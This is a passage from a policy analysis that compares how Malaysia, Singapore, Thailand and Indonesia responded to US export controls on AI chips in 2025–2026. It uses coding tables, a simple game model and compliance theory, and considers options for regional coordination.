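The analyst also has to decide what counts as a response. King's College London's *Countries that have prosecuted WMD export control violators* (2015) points out that many states with export control laws may never have prosecuted anyone, and that the number of prosecutions doesn't measure how well a system works. The test below therefore treats speed, scope and enforcement as separate outcomes:

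- **Speed:** did the government take a concrete step on AI chips, beyond a statement, before the November 2026 rule?
- **Scope:** had it asked operators to check or refuse tenants by early December 2026?
- **Enforcement:** had it charged anyone in an AI chip case by then?

### What each factor predicts

A highly exposed country might act early, regulate tenants and prosecute offenders to keep its chip supply, or it might do none of these things for fear of losing its Chinese tenants. A simple calculation shows when each response is more likely.

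Let S be what the country would lose if chips stopped arriving, T what it would lose if strict rules drove tenants away, and C the cost of administering the rules. Let d be how much strict rules reduce the probability of a cut-off. Strict rules are worth adopting if d × S > T + C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that S is $10 billion, T is $2 billion and C is $0.1 billion. The rules are then worthwhile if they reduce the probability of a cut-off by more than 21 percentage points. If the industry doubles, so that S is $20 billion and T is $4 billion, this threshold barely changes, to 20.5 points. But if S stays at $10 billion and T rises to $5 billion, the threshold rises to 51 points. The size of a country's exposure therefore matters much less than the balance between chips (S) and tenants (T), and the China-linked share of capacity is a poor measure of that balance.

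The government's guess about d also matters, because a minister who thinks Washington will impose restrictions whatever the country does has little reason to upset tenants.

The prediction is clearer if governments respond to reputational stakes. A government whose country is under suspicion should then act early and visibly, and should want some prosecutions to point to. It has less reason to regulate activities that nobody has criticised yet.

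Regulatory capacity should affect all three outcomes, because a state with a usable law and trained staff can act sooner, reach further and build cases. It should matter least for statements, which any ministry can issue in a day.

### Coding the four countries

The table codes exposure as high if more than 45% of live capacity is China-linked, and reputational stakes as high if US lawmakers or a reported draft US rule had singled the country out before November 2026. The rating for regulatory capacity is a judgment based on laws and agencies that existed before 2025. It excludes prosecutions because using them both to measure regulatory capacity and to test its effect would be circular.

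| | Malaysia | Singapore | Thailand | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| High reputational stakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High capacity | Yes, with gaps | Yes | No, but arguable | No |
| Speed | Yes: permit, July 2025 | Yes: arrests, February 2025 | No known step | No known step |
| Scope | Yes: notice about seven companies | No | No | Yes: advice on customers and workloads |
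| Enforcement | No: investigation only | Yes: five people charged | No | No |

Each explanation makes 12 predictions, one for each outcome in each country. The next table counts how many were right.

| Explanation | Speed (of 4) | Scope (of 4) | Enforcement (of 4) | Total (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure leads a state to act, to protect its chips | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| High exposure leads a state to hold back, to protect its tenants | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
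| High reputational stakes lead a state to act | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| High capacity leads a state to act | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The two exposure rows add up to 12 because their predictions are opposite. Anyone who chose between them for each country after seeing its response could "explain" every case. This is a serious problem for any commentary that attributes both Malaysia's speed and Thailand's slowness to exposure.

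Regulatory capacity correctly predicts how quickly all four countries responded. It wrongly predicts the scope of the response in Singapore, which could have asked operators about their tenants but didn't, and in Indonesia, which asked despite its scattered laws. It also doesn't explain why Malaysia has charged nobody.

Nine out of twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. Each of the four explanations predicts a different pattern of yes and no across the four countries, out of 16 possible patterns. If coin tosses had decided the outcomes, any one outcome would match one of the explanations perfectly a quarter of the time, and at least one of the three outcomes would do so 58% of the time.

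The result also depends on how the two middle cases are coded. If Malaysia counts as lacking capacity, because it had no record of who was importing chips, the score for capacity falls to 8. If Thailand counts as capable, because it has had a trade control act since 2019, the score falls to 6, no better than guessing. The two are coded differently because Malaysia's act is nine years older and has an established permit system, but a reasonable person could disagree.

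### Why Malaysia moved before Thailand

Malaysia and Thailand have similar China-linked shares and faced the same draft US restrictions in July 2025. Malaysia announced its permit within two weeks, but Thailand had announced nothing comparable sixteen months later. Neither the China-linked share nor the draft rule alone can explain that difference.

Fulcrum describes Thailand as "more exposed", which makes the two countries' responses harder to explain if exposure prompts governments to act. The calculation above suggests a possible explanation. Malaysia already had a large industry that needed new chips, while much of Thailand's still consisted of approved projects, including a very large one for TikTok. Malaysia may therefore have been protecting its chip supply, while Thailand was protecting future tenants. This fits the facts, but neither government has published its reasoning, and an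 explanation like this is easy to construct afterwards.

Another possible explanation is that Malaysia's ministry could conveniently announce a permit under an existing act, without asking parliament. Thailand also had an act, but its officials had less experience using it. A record of whether Thai officials considered a permit in 2025 and, if so, why they dropped it would be better evidence. It would support the capacity explanation if it showed that Thai law didn't allow a permit, or the exposure explanation if it showed that investors had objected.

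### Why Singapore's controls did not keep it off the list

Singapore has the strongest controls of the four, yet BIS put it on the list of five. This is evidence against the claim that capable states can expect better treatment from Washington, but not against capacity as an explanation of what Singapore did.

The size of Singapore's chip trade may explain the listing, since even a low rate of diversion could involve many chips. If a country handles 100,000 chips and 1% are diverted, it loses 1,000, while a less well-run country that handles 5,000 and loses 10% loses 500. An American official who cares about the total would worry more about the first country.

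The listing may also lead other governments to conclude from Singapore's experience that strict rules hardly change the risk of a licence requirement. If so, d in the calculation above is small and tenants look relatively more important. These governments might still act to avoid heavier penalties, such as import restrictions.

### Do states fail to comply because they can't or because they won't?

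Political scientists and lawyers have debated a similar question for over thirty years, mostly about treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states rarely set out to break their commitments, and that most failures come from unclear treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic changes take.

Chayes and Chayes give several reasons for expecting states to comply with treaties. Weighing the advantages and disadvantages of every decision again takes a lot of work, so officials follow an established rule unless something changes. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests and don't have to sign them, and governments feel some obligation to keep their promises. But Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance. They assume that states tend to comply because the assumption is useful, and they treat the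 rival view, that states comply only when it suits them, as an assumption too.

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs writes that the "managerial school", which grew from such work, treats formal enforcement as almost irrelevant. If violations are rarely deliberate, clear rules and technical help should do more good than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually good but think the managerial school draws the wrong lesson from it. Governments tend to choose treaties they can keep, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties require little. They give the example of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals by 75%, counts no more mistakes than in a rival district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestra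 now plays easier pieces.

The three therefore measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. To hold a 5% cut in place, each must threaten two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut larger than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but in general states are more tempted to cheat on deeper agreements, so those agreements need heavier punishment.

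#### Applying the dispute to chip controls

Host governments never agreed to the November 2026 rule. That weakens the case for expecting them to comply, because much of Chayes and Chayes's argument rests on consent and negotiation. The argument applies more directly to Malaysia, which has made some promises on export controls in its trade agreement with the United States.

The three causes of failure that Chayes and Chayes identify are still easy to find: the phrase "tolerate evasion" is unclear, Malaysia lacked import records, and operators had 90 days to get licences. They also describe how governments can follow the letter of a rule while avoiding its purpose. International trade rules banned import quotas, so Nixon administration officials got Japanese steelmakers to limit their sales "voluntarily". A host government could similarly stop re-exports while letting Chinese companies rent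 the same chips, which Malaysia's idea of "domestic use" might allow.

The responses look more like what Downs and colleagues would expect. Singapore prosecuted fraud, which its law already prohibited. Malaysia's permit did not apply to tenants, and Indonesia's advice carried no penalty. By early December, none of the four had clearly required operators to turn away large Chinese customers in general, which would have been a much bigger change from existing policy. Singapore's reluctance is hard to explain by a lack of capacity.

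A defender of the managerial view could reply that the rule on remote access was only two weeks old, which is a good reply for now but will weaken with time. If binding tenant checks follow after BIS clarifies the rule, supplies names and trains inspectors, the managerial view will look better. If the checks appear only after a threat to restrict imports, Downs and colleagues will have the better case.

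Cold War experience is a reason to expect more resistance as American demands grow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. BIS has similarly expanded its controls, which first covered shipments to China, then Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere, and then computing that Chinese companies rent. But CoCom's members were allies who decided on controls together, whereas Malaysia and Indonesia had no vote on the November rule.

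#### Statistical studies of export controls

Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth applied the same dispute to export controls in *Complying by Denying* (2011). UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required states to adopt adequate controls, but many had not. The study compared countries statistically and found that a state's capacity was a better guide than its incentives to whether it had developed controls.

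This only partly supports Mako. The study explains why countries adopt controls on weapons technology, which few governments openly oppose. AI chips in commercial data centres bring in tenants and investment, so governments have a stronger motive to delay controls on them. Wealthy states also tend to have more capacity, and they differ from poor states in many other ways.

*Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a later doctoral dissertation with broader data, found more mixed results. It covers all UN members from 2006 to 2015 and reports that states worldwide had carried out fewer than half of the resolution's obligations. Better implementation was associated with economic capacity and foreign aid, as the managerial view predicts, but also with security interests and political will, which fit the enforcement view better.

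Transit hubs also did more, as did members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries that avoid formally aligning with a major power. All four Southeast Asian countries belong to the movement, so membership can't explain the differences among them. The results are correlations, and aid may go to governments that had already decided to act.

### Other explanations

Mako's factors may leave out the real cause. American trade pressure, Chinese pressure, security ties and domestic politics could each have influenced governments' responses in ways the coding table doesn't capture.

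#### American leverage

There is good evidence that American pressure can change what third countries sell. In *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, Peterson (2021) examined trade between pairs of countries after the Cold War in goods with both civilian and military uses. When the United States imposed relevant sanctions on a country, other countries tended to export fewer of these goods to it. Peterson argues that this happens because governments tighten their controls and companies decide the trade has become too risky.

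The reaction of lenders and Nvidia in November 2026 is an example of the company route. But the sanctions Peterson studied concerned issues such as weapons programmes, terrorism and human rights abuse, so third countries may be less willing to help restrict ordinary AI development in China.

A crude test of the government route compares chip policy with tariff threats. In July 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs of 36% on Thailand, 32% on Indonesia and 25% on Malaysia, while Singapore faced the 10% base rate. If trade threats had determined who acted on chips, Thailand would have acted first and Singapore last, but the actual order was close to the reverse. Because the tariffs were not about chips, this is evidence against only the simplest version of the explanation.

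Leverage does fit the timing of Malaysia's permit, which came a week after the tariff threat and shortly after the report of the draft chip rule. Seer and Tseng note that the trade agreement signed that October included clauses meant to stop Malaysia from jeopardising essential US interests. It also included an expansion of trade and investment, which they value at roughly $150 billion.

The history of Malaysia's trade control law also fits. Parliament passed it in 2010, six years after news broke that a factory near Kuala Lumpur had made parts for Libya's nuclear programme. The law offered Malaysia little security benefit. American political and economic inducements seem to have mattered, along with a new prime minister who wanted better relations with Washington.

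American leverage may therefore be needed to explain why Malaysia acted in 2025, but it can't explain why Thailand didn't.

#### Pressure from Beijing

A government that fears China is likely to avoid naming Chinese companies, keep its rules vague and continue to accept Chinese tenants. All four governments have done at least some of this. But China is the largest trading partner of all four, so general dependence on China is a weak explanation for why some responded faster than others.

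Chinese retaliation is also hard to observe. In *The Double-edged Sword of China's Export Control Application in Southeast Asia*, Gong (2026) finds that China rarely applies export controls openly and bluntly against Southeast Asian countries. It can still use licensing requirements, delays or informal guidance to discourage governments from moving too close to Washington. In 2017, China restricted exports of the dredging equipment needed to build artificial islands without naming its targets, but observers widely believed the measure was aimed at its rivals in the South China Sea.

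A more recent case involved Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. After the American company Meta bought it, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that the sale needed investigating under export control law. This put pressure on Chinese founders and their buyers, and shows that Beijing can still act against a company that has moved to Singapore, but it isn't evidence that China punished Singapore for its policy on Nvidia chips.

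China also has reasons for restraint. Gong argues that its companies increasingly depend on Southeast Asia for production and markets, and harsh controls could make host governments wary of Chinese suppliers. Chinese AI companies that rent chips in Johor would be among the first to suffer if Beijing damaged the industry there.

The best evidence of Beijing's influence would be a delayed licence or a private warning, followed by a change in a host country's chip policy. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, refused to accept conditions that kept Chinese investors out. Pressure from Beijing could explain his refusal, but wanting the investment could explain it equally well.

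#### Security ties

The order in which governments cooperated doesn't match the strength of their military ties to the United States. Singapore, which has close defence ties with Washington but no alliance treaty, acted first, and non-aligned Malaysia came second. Thailand, a treaty ally, was slower than both. BIS also listed Thailand and Brazil, which Washington has designated a major non-NATO ally, so security ties didn't protect either country from restrictions.

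Defence ties may help in less visible ways, such as by making officials more willing to share evidence. But Singapore complained that it got little help from American investigators, which suggests that defence ties don't guarantee even this.

#### Domestic politics

Domestic politics is a plausible explanation for Thailand's slow start. On 1 July 2025, a court suspended the prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra. Fighting broke out on the border with Cambodia later that month, and the court removed her in August. A chip permit could easily have been a low priority. But the crisis explains the delay in the summer of 2025 better than the delay over the next sixteen months, and nobody seems to have shown that it stopped a measure officials had prepared.

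Malaysia's industrial plans gave its government a reason to protect its access to Western technology. *AI Competition in Southeast Asia* (Noor, 2025) reports that before Malaysia introduced the permit, it signed a ten-year, $250 million agreement with the chip-design company Arm. It hoped to move from packaging other companies' chips to designing its own. Indonesia had similar ambitions but responded more slowly. Noor reports that its new sovereign wealth fund planned to put $20 billion into more than 20 projects, some of them in AI.

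Domestic politics is the hardest of these explanations to reject, because researchers can nearly always find a local event that could explain a delay. It would be more convincing if they used it to make a prediction in advance, for instance that governments with powerful local data-centre owners will resist disclosure of tenants until those owners get licences.

### Comparisons outside the four countries

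#### Brazil

Brazil is the most useful comparison because it received the same licence requirement without a similar record of diversion cases. It is the only Latin American country on the list, according to Lucas (2026) in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that BIS never explained why Brazil was included, and that the most likely reason is the TikTok-linked data-centre project at the port of Pecém. If so, one unfinished Chinese-linked project may have mattered more than Brazil's past conduct.

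Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres encouraged by Redata, a government incentive scheme. Brazil's exposure, like much of Thailand's, is thus mostly in projects it still wants to build. Brazil has been on the list too briefly for its response to tell us much about capacity or reputation.

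#### Vietnam

BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Vietnam in November 2023, three years before it did so for the countries on the new list. Vietnam issued a decree on strategic trade control in October 2025. Noor attributes Vietnam's appeal to foreign manufacturers to its low labour costs and closeness to China, and names Samsung as the country's largest foreign investor. Vietnam therefore had less reason than Malaysia to protect Chinese data-centre tenants, but strong reasons to protect its access to foreign technology and markets. This supports the idea that the balance between these two interests matters more than total exposure.

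#### The Philippines

The Philippines can't show whether capacity or security ties make governments respond to pressure, because it was never under much pressure. It has had a strategic trade law since 2015 and is an American treaty ally, so its absence from the November list is consistent with either explanation. But BIS also had less reason to list it, because its data-centre industry is much smaller than Malaysia's and it has had no diversion scandal comparable to Megaspeed.

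#### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States. Both have needed American licences since 2023, and their national AI plans depend on very large numbers of American chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

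This is consistent with these governments protecting their chip supply, since losing American chips would have harmed their countries far more than losing Chinese customers. They may also have found it easier to make credible promises, because each deal involved one state-backed buyer. Malaysia would have to make similar promises for 117 projects with many owners. The Gulf states could also offer large investments in the United States, so their success doesn't show that security conditions alone would get Indonesia the same result.

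### What this evidence can't settle

Washington chose the five listed countries because it judged them risky. Studying only those countries can't show whether a good response keeps a country off the list, because any country whose response succeeded would be missing from the sample. Adding unlisted countries helps only if they faced a similar risk. The Philippines probably didn't, and Vietnam and the Gulf states are unlisted because they already needed licences.

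A country's policies also change its exposure. Suppose a country has 1,000 MW of data centre capacity in use, half of it China-linked, and strict rules drive 200 MW of Chinese tenants abroad. If nobody replaces them, 300 MW of the remaining 800 MW is China-linked, and the share falls from 50% to 37.5%. An analyst who measured exposure only after the rules took effect would conclude that lower exposure led to stricter rules, when the rules had reduced the exposure.

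This may have happened in Singapore, whose earlier pause on new data centres probably pushed some demand across the border into Johor, lowering Singapore's exposure and raising Malaysia's. The exposure figures in the coding table date from 2026, after Singapore's arrests and Malaysia's permit, so they aren't a reliable measure of the exposure the two governments faced when they acted.

The countries don't respond independently either. The dissertation on Resolution 1540 found that a state's implementation was linked to that of other states in its region. Thailand's investment chief was reassured that the country's competitors faced the same rule. If Thailand was waiting to see what Malaysia did, their responses can't be treated as separate tests of why countries responded differently.

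Some of the "no" entries in the coding table may also reflect poor information. For example, one undisclosed Thai case opened before November 2026 would change the entry for speed and reduce the score for capacity from 9 to 8.

A fairer test will be possible after the licence deadline in February 2027, and analysts can set their coding rules and predictions now. If regulatory capacity matters most, Singapore should be the first to introduce binding tenant checks. If tenants matter most, Malaysia and Thailand should delay such checks even with outside help. If American leverage matters most, the first country to introduce them should be the one Washington has threatened most directly.

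## Coordinating with neighbouring states

Malaysia and its neighbours each have a stake in how strictly the others regulate chips. If Malaysia required every data centre to name its tenants' parent companies, some Chinese tenants might move to Indonesia or Thailand. If it did nothing, its neighbours could suffer, because the United States put Malaysia and three other Southeast Asian countries under one licence requirement in November 2026. By early December these governments had made almost no joint announcements about chips, and each was mostly talking to Washington by itself.

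### How tenants and shipments move

How easily a tenant can leave depends on who owns the servers. A company that rents computing power from a cloud provider only has to find free chips elsewhere, sign a new contract and copy its data. Copying a million gigabytes over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours. A colocation tenant that owns its servers has to ship them. Sending advanced chips from Johor to Batam in Indonesia is a re-export that needs an American licence.

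The November rule makes both kinds of move harder. A country can take in its neighbour's tenants only if it has spare chips or American permission to buy more, and the remote-access rule applies to large Chinese customers wherever they rent. Local rules now matter most for customers who hide their owners or split their rentals. A Chinese company renting 500 H100s in Johor and 300 at a linked site in Batam would exceed the American threshold, but each regulator would see only the chips in its own country.

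Singapore's earlier pause on new data centres probably helped Johor grow. This is the best example of demand crossing a border, but the pause had nothing to do with export controls. Nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese tenants that changed countries to escape stricter checks, so the size of that effect is unknown.

Shipments are better documented. The servers in Singapore's fraud case went on to Malaysia. Megaspeed had companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so no single police force could see all of its business.

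Restrictions can also affect several neighbouring states at once. Nvidia's halt on server shipments covered four, regardless of what each had done about diversion. More restrictions could follow, since US lawmakers want to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, as Wen reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026).

### A game between two neighbours

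A simple game with invented numbers shows when two neighbours would both choose to be strict. Each government can be strict, by making its data centres check their tenants, or lax. If both are strict, each gets 0. A lax government earns 10 from Chinese tenants if its neighbour is also lax, and 16 if the neighbour is strict, because some of the neighbour's tenants move to it. A strict government beside a lax one loses 3. A lax government also risks an American penalty of 40, so its expected penalty is 40p, where p is the chance that American officials detect what it allows.

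| Own choice | Neighbour's choice | Payoff | At p = 30% | At p = 36% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | Lax | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Lax | Strict | 16 − 40p | 4 | 1.6 | −4 |
| Lax | Lax | 10 − 40p | −2 | −4.4 | −10 |

At 30%, a government does better by being lax, whatever its neighbour does. If the neighbour is strict, a lax government gets 4 instead of 0. If the neighbour is lax, it gets −2 instead of −3. Both governments therefore choose to be lax and get −2 each, although both would have got 0 if they had been strict. At 50%, a government does better by being strict, whatever its neighbour does, so both choose to be strict and get 0 without any agreement.

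The turning points are the detection rates at which a government is indifferent:

- **Beside a strict neighbour**, being lax pays while 16 − 40p is above 0, so until p reaches 16 ÷ 40 = 40%.
- **Beside a lax neighbour**, being lax pays while 10 − 40p is above −3, so until p reaches 13 ÷ 40 = 32.5%.

Between 32.5% and 40%, each government does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour. At 36%, a lax government beside a strict one gets 1.6 and the strict one gets −3, and neither gains by switching. Both would prefer to be the lax one, so each has a reason to wait for the other to pass a law, or to make its own position hard to change by signing long contracts with Chinese tenants. If both stay lax, they get −4.4 each, the worst result in that column.

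Governments that coordinate won't always choose to be strict. When p is below 25%, 10 − 40p is positive, so two governments that could make a binding agreement would both prefer to be lax.

#### What shared records would change

Suppose officials detect 30% of violations using one country's records alone, and the neighbour's records would independently reveal 30% as well. With both sets of records, officials would miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of violations and detect 51%, which takes the detection rate past both turning points.

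Real records overlap, so the second set would add less. The first set misses 70% of cases. To reach 40%, the second has to reveal about one in seven of those, which adds 10 percentage points. That seems achievable for split rentals and cross-border shipments, where each country holds a different part of the evidence.

In the game, such an exchange raises each government's payoff from −2 to 0. A government that later wanted to be lax could stop sending its own records, but it couldn't stop its neighbour from recording what crossed the border.

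#### What the game leaves out

In the game, only the lax government incurs the penalty, but Singapore's place on the list of five suggests that strict governments can incur one too. Suppose instead that both neighbours incur the full penalty of 40 if American officials detect a violation in either country. If the chance of detection is 50% in each lax country, a strict government beside a lax one gets −3 − 20 = −23. If it becomes lax as well, the chance of at least one detection rises to 75%, but its payoff improves to 10 − 30 = −20.

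If its neighbour is lax, a government does better by being lax too, whatever the detection rate p. It gains 13 (from −3 to 10), while its expected penalty rises by 40p(1 − p), which is never more than 10. When the detection rate is above 40%, both governments being strict is stable, but so is both being lax. If American officials punish neighbours together, a higher chance of detection therefore isn't enough to ensure that both are strict. Each government also needs some reason to believe that the other will be strict.

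Governments face the same choice every year, which favours cooperation. At 30%, a government that breaks an agreement gets 4 in the first year, but if its neighbour responds in kind, it gets −2 in each later year, so two such years cancel the gain.

Differences in size make coordination harder. If Indonesia could earn 24 instead of 16 by taking in Malaysia's tenants, it would prefer to be lax while Malaysia was strict until detection reached 60%. The game also leaves out Chinese pressure, the cost of inspectors, and third countries that could attract tenants from both neighbours.

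### The coordination that exists

#### Malaysia and Singapore

On 13 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that it was working closely with Singapore and the United States to strengthen safeguards against chip smuggling. The same day, Teoh reports, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had received no formal request from either country about Megaspeed's chips, but that "we will, of course, collaborate". Officials may have been cooperating informally, but Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for 21 months, and a formal request to Malaysia, where the company was building a large data centre, would have been an obvious step.

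The two prime ministers have since discussed the American restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). Neither government had announced a joint measure by 6 December, and their positions differ. Singapore won't let companies use its territory to get around other countries' laws. Anwar accepts the rule for American firms but rejects limits on other investors, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports.

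#### ASEAN

ASEAN had an obvious occasion to respond, because its leaders were meeting in Manila when the United States announced the rule on 16 November. The reported results of the meetings concern other subjects:

- On 15 November the leaders agreed on "calibrated engagement" with Myanmar's post-coup regime (Frontier Myanmar's *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar* (2026)).
- On the 17th, ASEAN and Japan adopted a joint statement on economic resilience. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did raise arbitrary export restrictions, but 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択* (2026) reports this in connection with energy and critical minerals.
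- Later that day, the ASEAN-US summit called for ten principles on fighting online scams. *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* (See, 2026) describes this as a relatively low-priority agreement that avoided the region's most pressing AI concerns.

ASEAN appears to have made no decision or joint statement on AI chip controls. Its most relevant project is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a set of common rules for digital trade. Negotiators finished the text in May 2026, and members planned to sign it in November. It could give them shared standards to build on, but it isn't an export control agreement.

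Trump's most concrete results in Manila came from dealing with individual countries. He and the Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, signed a joint trade statement in a ceremony that lasted less than ten minutes, according to *Trump turns brief Manila stop into pre-Shenzhen leverage haul* (Wong, 2026). Under the deal, Thailand would remove tariffs on American exports, as The Star's *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026) reports. The United States had announced chip licences for Thailand the day before.

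#### Groups led by the United States

The largest American-led group is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and infrastructure for AI. Its founding declaration is non-binding (Ng, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, 2025). The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed it in December 2025. Finland, India, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates followed, and the Philippines became the thirteenth member in April 2026 (The Star, *The Philippines joins led US-led Pax Silica initiative*, 2026).

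The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, writes that Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian members in July. Malaysia and Indonesia had signed separate trade agreements with Washington instead.

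On 15 November, ten Pax Silica members (the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed the San Francisco Declaration, which deals more directly with diversion. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and on protecting it from illicit transfer and unauthorised access, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no treaty-like duties. One of the declaration's five working groups will cover technology security. Singapore signed the day before the United States announced that Singapore would need chip licences, so signing evidently didn't exempt it.

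The State Department has also proposed a shared cargo-checking system called the Silicon Highway, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in funding. It would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and let approved shippers through faster. The plan allows for expansion to other countries. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money or begun work (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

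### Designs for closer coordination

Five kinds of cooperation look feasible, and ministries could start most of them without a treaty.

| Design | Who gains most | Who pays | Effect of unequal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared importer and ownership records | Malaysia, which lacks import records | Singapore, which would supply much of the data; companies that lose some secrecy | Countries with poor records receive more than they give |
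| Common permit definitions | Traders who ship through several countries | Countries that sell many chips to China, if the list grows | Indonesia has no single law to put the definitions in |
| Mutual notice of refusals | The country a refused trader tries next | Companies that officials refuse by mistake | Only countries with permits have refusals to report |
| Joint training | Countries with few skilled inspectors | Whoever supplies the trainers | The gap narrows, but slowly |
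| Common position towards Washington | Thailand and Indonesia | Singapore, which already has its own talks | Members can't all make the same promises |

**Shared records** would help most against diversion. Singapore's customs service already collects the brand and model of traded goods. If Singapore recorded 5,000 AI servers leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only 4,600 arriving, officials would know to look for the other 400. Malaysia would also get part of the importer list it has asked Washington for, though only for chips that physically passed through Singapore.

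Ownership records are more sensitive, but a government wouldn't have to hand over a whole register. A Malaysian regulator could send Singapore the name of a tenant and ask only whether its ultimate parent was in China. The two governments would probably need a new agreement, since Singapore's strategic goods law limits what officials may tell foreign investigators.

**Common definitions** would stop traders from looking for a country whose permit rules don't mention AI chips. The obvious choice is the American definition, based on TPP, but BIS can change it at any time, so the four would have to decide whether to adopt each change automatically. Their chip exports to China also differ greatly. Southeast Asia exported $43.4 billion of integrated circuits and parts to China in 2023, according to trade data in Fulcrum, with Singapore and Malaysia accounting for three-quarters and Indonesia for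 about 0.1%. Most of these are presumably ordinary chips that a TPP threshold wouldn't affect, but Singapore and Malaysia have much more to lose if a common list expands.

The definitions would also have to cover how chips are used. A shared export permit would not cover a Chinese tenant using chips in a Johor data centre, and each country could interpret Malaysia's phrase "domestic use" differently.

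**Notice of refusals** is probably the easiest of the five. When Malaysia refused a permit, its officials would send the trader's name, the goods and the reason to the other three governments. Nearly all the notices would come from Malaysia at present, because it is the only one of the four with a permit aimed at AI chips. The others could report tenants that data centres had turned away. A refused company should have a way to correct mistakes, because one wrong decision by Malaysia could otherwise shut it out of all four markets.

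**Joint training** is easy to agree on because it upsets hardly anyone. It would work best on real cases, such as sending Malaysian and Indonesian inspectors to both ends of a link between Johor and Batam. The benefits could disappear quickly if data centres hired the trained staff, and training can't help a government that doesn't want to investigate.

**A common position** would mean asking Washington for the same things, such as criteria for leaving the list of five, a definition of "tolerate evasion" and the names of importers. The four could file a joint comment on the interim rule by 19 January 2027 without binding themselves to anything. In a Fulcrum commentary, Gerald Mako recommends regional coordination so that governments can avoid "being played off against each other by external powers".

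American officials would want something in return, and Singapore could promise tenant checks much sooner than Indonesia. If all four countries had to make the same promise, they could offer only what the least prepared of them could deliver. They could instead ask for a standard that applies to each data centre separately. A well-run site in Batam could then qualify before Indonesia's ministries had settled which of them was in charge.

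### What the European Union's common law requires

The European Union's system is more integrated than any of these designs. Its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has applied since September 2021 to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. All 27 member states use the same control list, and the regulation is law in each of them without a vote in the national parliament. But national authorities decide on most licences, and each country runs its own inspections and sets its own penalties.

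A licence from one member state is valid throughout the EU, so a careless authority in one country can undermine the others. The regulation therefore makes authorities share their refusals. If Germany has refused a deal and a company proposes essentially the same one in Italy, Italian officials must consult Germany before they approve it. They can still say yes, but they have to tell the other member states and explain why.

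Even with this system, governments don't always act together. In 2023 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for some advanced chipmaking machines that weren't on the common list. The regulation allows such national measures for reasons of public security.

ASEAN could copy the EU's consultation rule fairly easily, but not the institutions that support it. The EU has a court that can rule against a member state, a commission that can bring the case, and a shared electronic system for licensing officials. ASEAN has no institutions with comparable powers over trade controls.

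ASEAN countries have one advantage over EU members, because they can check what a lax neighbour sends them. A server going from Malaysia to Thailand has to pass through customs, while most listed goods move between EU members without a licence.

The EU model would also leave the largest gap open, because the regulation covers the electronic transfer of controlled software and technology but doesn't clearly cover renting computing power. A Southeast Asian version might stop a server from being shipped to Shenzhen but allow a company there to rent it.

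### The case against coordination

#### Competition for investment

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA, and its neighbours would like a larger share. For them, stricter rules in Johor are an opportunity to attract investment. A government that has promised voters jobs may not want to give up that opportunity for a common standard.

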